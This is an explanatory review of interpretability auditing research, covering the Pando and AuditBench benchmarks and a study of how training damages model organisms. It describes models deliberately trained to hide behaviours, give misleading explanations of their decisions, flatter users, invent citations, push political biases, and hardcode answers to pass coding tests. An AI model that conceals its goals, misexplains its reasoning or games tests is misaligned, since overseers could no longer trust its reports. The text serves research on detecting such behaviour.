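A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a known behaviour so that they can test whether a tool reveals it. The test can mislead if the model will describe the behaviour when asked, because an auditor with a white-box tool may then succeed for reasons unrelated to the model's internals.

To separate the two, *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controls what its model organisms say about themselves. Each model makes a yes-or-no decision based on ten named fields. In one scenario, the fields describe a car, including its colour, price and condition, and the model decides whether to recommend buying it. The other two scenarios are about choosing films and identifying policy violations.

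The hidden rule is a decision tree that uses between one and four of the ten fields. For example, a tree with two fields might first check whether the car is new, then compare its price with one limit for new cars or another for used cars. A tree with four fields contains 15 checks.

Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, on 100,000 examples of each rule. They kept only models that followed the rule more than 95% of the time. The models had one of three kinds of training:

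- **Faithful explanations.** The model learned to give its decision and the true reason for it.
- **No explanations.** The model learned to give only its decision.
- **Misleading explanations.** The model learned to give the right decision with a reason taken from a different rule, which used none of the same fields.

There were 720 models, 20 for each combination of scenario, tree size and training. The auditor was a pair of language models. GPT-5.1 received ten inputs, the audited model's decisions on them and one tool's output for them, and wrote down the rule it inferred. GPT-4.1 then used this rule to predict the audited model's decisions on 90 other inputs.

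### The most a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much any white-box tool can improve these predictions. D stands for the ten examples, V for the model's own explanation, W for the tool's output, X for a new input and Y for the model's decision on it. Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets, which also sees X. The result is

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

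The conditional mutual information I(Y; W | D, V, X) measures how much W reduces uncertainty about the decision Y for someone who already knows the examples D, the explanation V and the new input X. Its unit is the nat, which is based on natural logarithms. Learning the result of a fair coin toss gives about 0.69 nats.

The proof has four steps:

1. If the probability of "yes" is p, the best guess is right with probability ½ + |p − ½|.
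2. Seeing W may change p. The average gain in accuracy can't exceed the average size of that change.
3. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits the size of the change to the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.
4. The average of these square roots is at most the square root of the average, and the average divergence is the mutual information.

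If a faithful explanation states the whole rule, V and X already determine the decision, so W can't reduce the uncertainty further. The limit is then zero, and even a perfect tool is useless for this task. For a tool to add 5 percentage points of accuracy, its output must supply at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats, which is a small amount of information.

But information doesn't guarantee a gain. Suppose an auditor gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, and a tool changes this to 0.8 or 1 with equal probability. The tool supplies about 0.075 nats, so the formula allows a gain of up to 19 points, but the actual gain is zero because "yes" is still the best guess either way.

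The lower limit of zero applies only to an ideal predictor, which can ignore a useless tool. A real auditor may trust a tool's output too much and do worse than it would have without the tool.

### Which tools helped in Pando

The table shows the percentage of decisions that the auditor predicted correctly, averaged over all three scenarios and all tree sizes.

| Added to the ten examples | No explanations | Faithful | Misleading |
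|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient saliency | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

The model's own explanations helped most when they were faithful. When they were absent or misleading, the two gradient-based methods helped most, with gains of roughly 3 to 5 points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable gain, and circuit tracing did somewhat worse than no tool in two of the three columns.

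Each figure has a margin of about ±2 points, so plain gradient saliency's advantage is less certain than RelP's. The ranking was similar for 3 to 50 examples. With three examples, RelP's lead over no tool grew to about 10 points in both the "no explanations" and "misleading" groups.

RelP helped auditors identify the right fields more than it helped them recover the whole rule. An auditor can learn that price matters, for example, without learning the price at which the decision changes. Zhong and colleagues scored the fields in each inferred rule with F1, which falls if the auditor misses a relevant field or includes an irrelevant one. For models without explanations, RelP raised F1 from 61.6% to 78.4%. With four-field rules, F1 rose by 22.7 points but accuracy rose by only 3.6 points.

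To find out why the other tools failed, Zhong and colleagues analysed the tools' scores for the five two-valued fields in 80 car-buying models. Whether a field was in the rule explained an additional 56% of the variation in scores for RelP and 19% for gradient saliency, but only 2% for the logit lens. Almost half the variation in the logit lens scores came from which field was being scored. A tool can therefore detect that the model represents a car's brand without showing whether the brand affects the decision.

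### White-box access for a high-level answer

The successful methods need white-box access, but they are high-level explainers because their scores describe how the whole model's decision depended on the parts of the input. The less successful methods described what the model represented at particular layers or how its internal features were connected. Pando's results therefore support access to internals, but they don't show that auditors benefit from looking at individual tensors.

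The sparse autoencoder test also used gradients, but to rank internal features instead of input fields, and the auditor did no better than with no tool. One plausible reason is that the auditor had to write a rule about fields, so it could use a score for each field directly but had to work out what automatically generated descriptions of internal features implied about the fields.

This also means the task favours high-level explainers. Predicting a model's decisions is a question about its inputs and outputs, and Pando doesn't test whether a tool would help a developer change the rule inside the model.

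The comparison also puts black-box methods at a disadvantage, because the auditor saw ten randomly chosen inputs and couldn't pick its own. An auditor with free black-box access could change one field at a time and see whether the decision changed, as occlusion does. Another black-box method in the study relied on prior knowledge that the rule was a decision tree. It took a vote among trees that fitted the ten examples and reached 77.1% for models without explanations and 78.5% for those with misleading ones. RelP, the best white-box tool, was only 0.2 points better in the misleading group, so knowing the form of the rule helped nearly as much as using RelP.

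Further tuning helped little. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, try 78 variations over about 25 hours, and the best was only 1 to 2 points more accurate than RelP. The failures are more worrying because the models were small and their rules simple, and real faults are probably harder to find.

### AuditBench and open-ended investigation

AuditBench tests a less restricted kind of audit. The auditor can send as many messages as its budget allows, and must find what is wrong with a model without knowing what to look for. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 14 hidden behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B, which has about 30 times as many weights as Pando's. The behaviours include flattering users, inventing citations and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

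Each model learned one of 14 behaviours, either from documents that described it or from sample conversations that demonstrated it. The model was then trained not to reveal the behaviour, either with examples of suitable answers or with a stronger method that also penalized answers that revealed it. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess described the hidden behaviour.

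With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best black-box tool raised this to 58.0%, and two others reached 53.2% and 51.6%. All three used a second language model to generate varied prompts. When the auditor had to write the prompts for the same three techniques itself, it succeeded in 34.5% to 35.0% of runs.

White-box tools did less well, and how much they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The table averages results across five tools: sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and two forms of steering (adding a direction to the model's activations).

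| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against disclosure | Effect of white-box tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | Rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Documents | Stronger | Fell by 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Milder | Almost none, at about 34% |
| Conversations | Stronger | Fell by 3.8 points |

Activation oracles and one form of steering were the strongest tools, each beating ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit for any type of model. Steering towards honesty lowered overall success to 22.3%.

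AuditBench and Pando aren't direct replications of each other. None of AuditBench's white-box tools scored the parts of an input, the kind of method that worked best in Pando. Zhong and colleagues also object that AuditBench doesn't limit the number of messages, so the auditor can often get the hidden information from the model's answers. This makes AuditBench a poor test of how much information the internals contain, but a better test of whether a white-box tool helps an auditor who can already talk to the model.

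### A hidden view on AI regulation

Low-level inspection can help an auditor, as it did with models that had learned to express scepticism about AI regulation only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. The auditor discovered this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat and 8 of 16 using a sparse autoencoder, when testing the version trained with documents and the milder method against disclosure.

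The autoencoder showed active features related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. This low-level evidence gave the auditor a topic to ask about, and the auditor kept asking until the model's answers revealed the bias. The features alone hadn't established what the model would say.

The auditor did even better on the same model with other tools, succeeding in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles and in 15 of 16 with either of two black-box tools. It could therefore find the topic with or without access to internals.

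None of the white-box tools helped with another behaviour, in which the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely revealed it, but audits with a black-box tool succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

### Evidence that the auditor didn't use

A tool can produce relevant evidence without helping the auditor reach the right conclusion. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and found three causes.

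Auditors often did not use the tools they had. In two-thirds of the runs where one of the black-box tools was available, they never used it. Automating the work largely solved this problem, which helps explain why the automated versions performed much better.

Tools could also mislead the auditor. Steering models towards honesty often made them report faults they didn't have, and the auditor used its budget to investigate these. On the models that were otherwise easiest to audit, this lowered success by 11 points compared with ordinary chat.

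Even accurate evidence didn't always lead the auditor to the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming competitions, which was a strong clue. But the auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for this kind of cheating.

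The auditor made similar mistakes with black-box evidence. Summaries of test conversations described one model's growing enthusiasm quite directly, but the auditor interpreted it as sycophancy. This suggests that the auditor's reasoning was part of the problem, whatever kind of tool it used. A more capable auditor might make better use of the same evidence, so the low scores of white-box tools in AuditBench don't show that their output is useless. Kaur and colleagues found something similar in people, who missed most of the planted problems even though they had the relevant charts.

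### Damage from training

Both benchmarks assume that a model organism resembles an ordinary model apart from the behaviour researchers added. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) argues that this is often false. Narrow training can damage a model's general abilities, which may change how well interpretability tools work on it.

Eighty of Pando's car-buying models that had learned to give no explanations averaged 0.86 for chat quality and 0.47 for how natural their written reasoning looked, on a scale where 1 means no different from the original Gemma model. One model gave no reason when asked to explain its decision. This damage can put black-box methods at a disadvantage too, because a model that has lost the ability to explain itself is harder to question.

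Wang, Bau and Wallace then retrained the models on the same rules using direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This restored much of the lost quality. They reran nine of Pando's tools and compared the changes in each tool's accuracy with the changes in the models. The logit lens improved most on the models that recovered the most knowledge and chat ability. Changes in the quality measures accounted for about 25% of the variation in its improvement.

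A similar pattern appeared in 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), where the logit lens revealed more about the hidden behaviour in models with higher MMLU scores (rank correlation 0.76). That study's main finding was that interpretability results depend strongly on how researchers train the model organism.

The logit lens's poor result in Pando may be partly due to the condition of the models, which weakens any general claim that the lens doesn't work. However, an improvement after retraining doesn't show that the lens would become as useful as gradient methods, or even that it would help more than having no tool.

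Damage doesn't always make internals harder to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace also trained medical models to have biases related to patients' race, gender or age, and examined 163 of them with the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens. Among the racially biased models, the lens revealed more in those that had kept more medical knowledge, but among the gender-biased models, it revealed less in those that had kept better chat ability. No simple correction would therefore turn results for damaged models into results for healthy ones.

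Training can also make white-box tools look more effective than they are. Narrow fine-tuning sometimes leaves obvious traces of its subject in a model's activations, even when the model is processing unrelated text. Wang, Bau and Wallace found such traces in the *Lottery* models after the models were trained on documents. AuditBench's white-box tools helped only on models trained with documents, so similar traces may have contributed to their success. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning may make the AuditBench models easier to audit than models whose faults developed less directly.

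The evidence that damage affects the tools is only correlational, as Wang, Bau and Wallace point out. Training that preserves a model's abilities may also change how it represents the hidden behaviour, which could affect the tools independently of any damage. Their criticism of earlier work is slightly too broad. They list AuditBench as measuring only how often its models showed the intended behaviour, but Sheshadri and colleagues also checked for unintended behaviours and for damage to the models' ability to follow instructions.

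The objection counts more against applying either benchmark's ranking to ordinary models than against comparing tools within a benchmark, because each benchmark tested every tool on the same models. Even if Pando's models were damaged, the gradient methods led to better predictions than the other white-box tools in all three groups.

Some of the damage is avoidable. Wang, Bau and Wallace blended a fine-tuned model's weights with those of the original:

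W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_fine-tuned

The value of q sets how much of the effect of fine-tuning remains, from none at 0 to all at 1. In a model biased by patients' age, the bias still appeared in roughly three-quarters of test cases when q was lowered to 0.8, about as often as before. It became too weak to count as successfully trained only at 0.6 or below. As q fell, the model's medical accuracy and the naturalness of its reasoning moved back towards the original model's levels. Researchers could use this method to make less damaged versions of existing model organisms and test whether the same tools still perform best.
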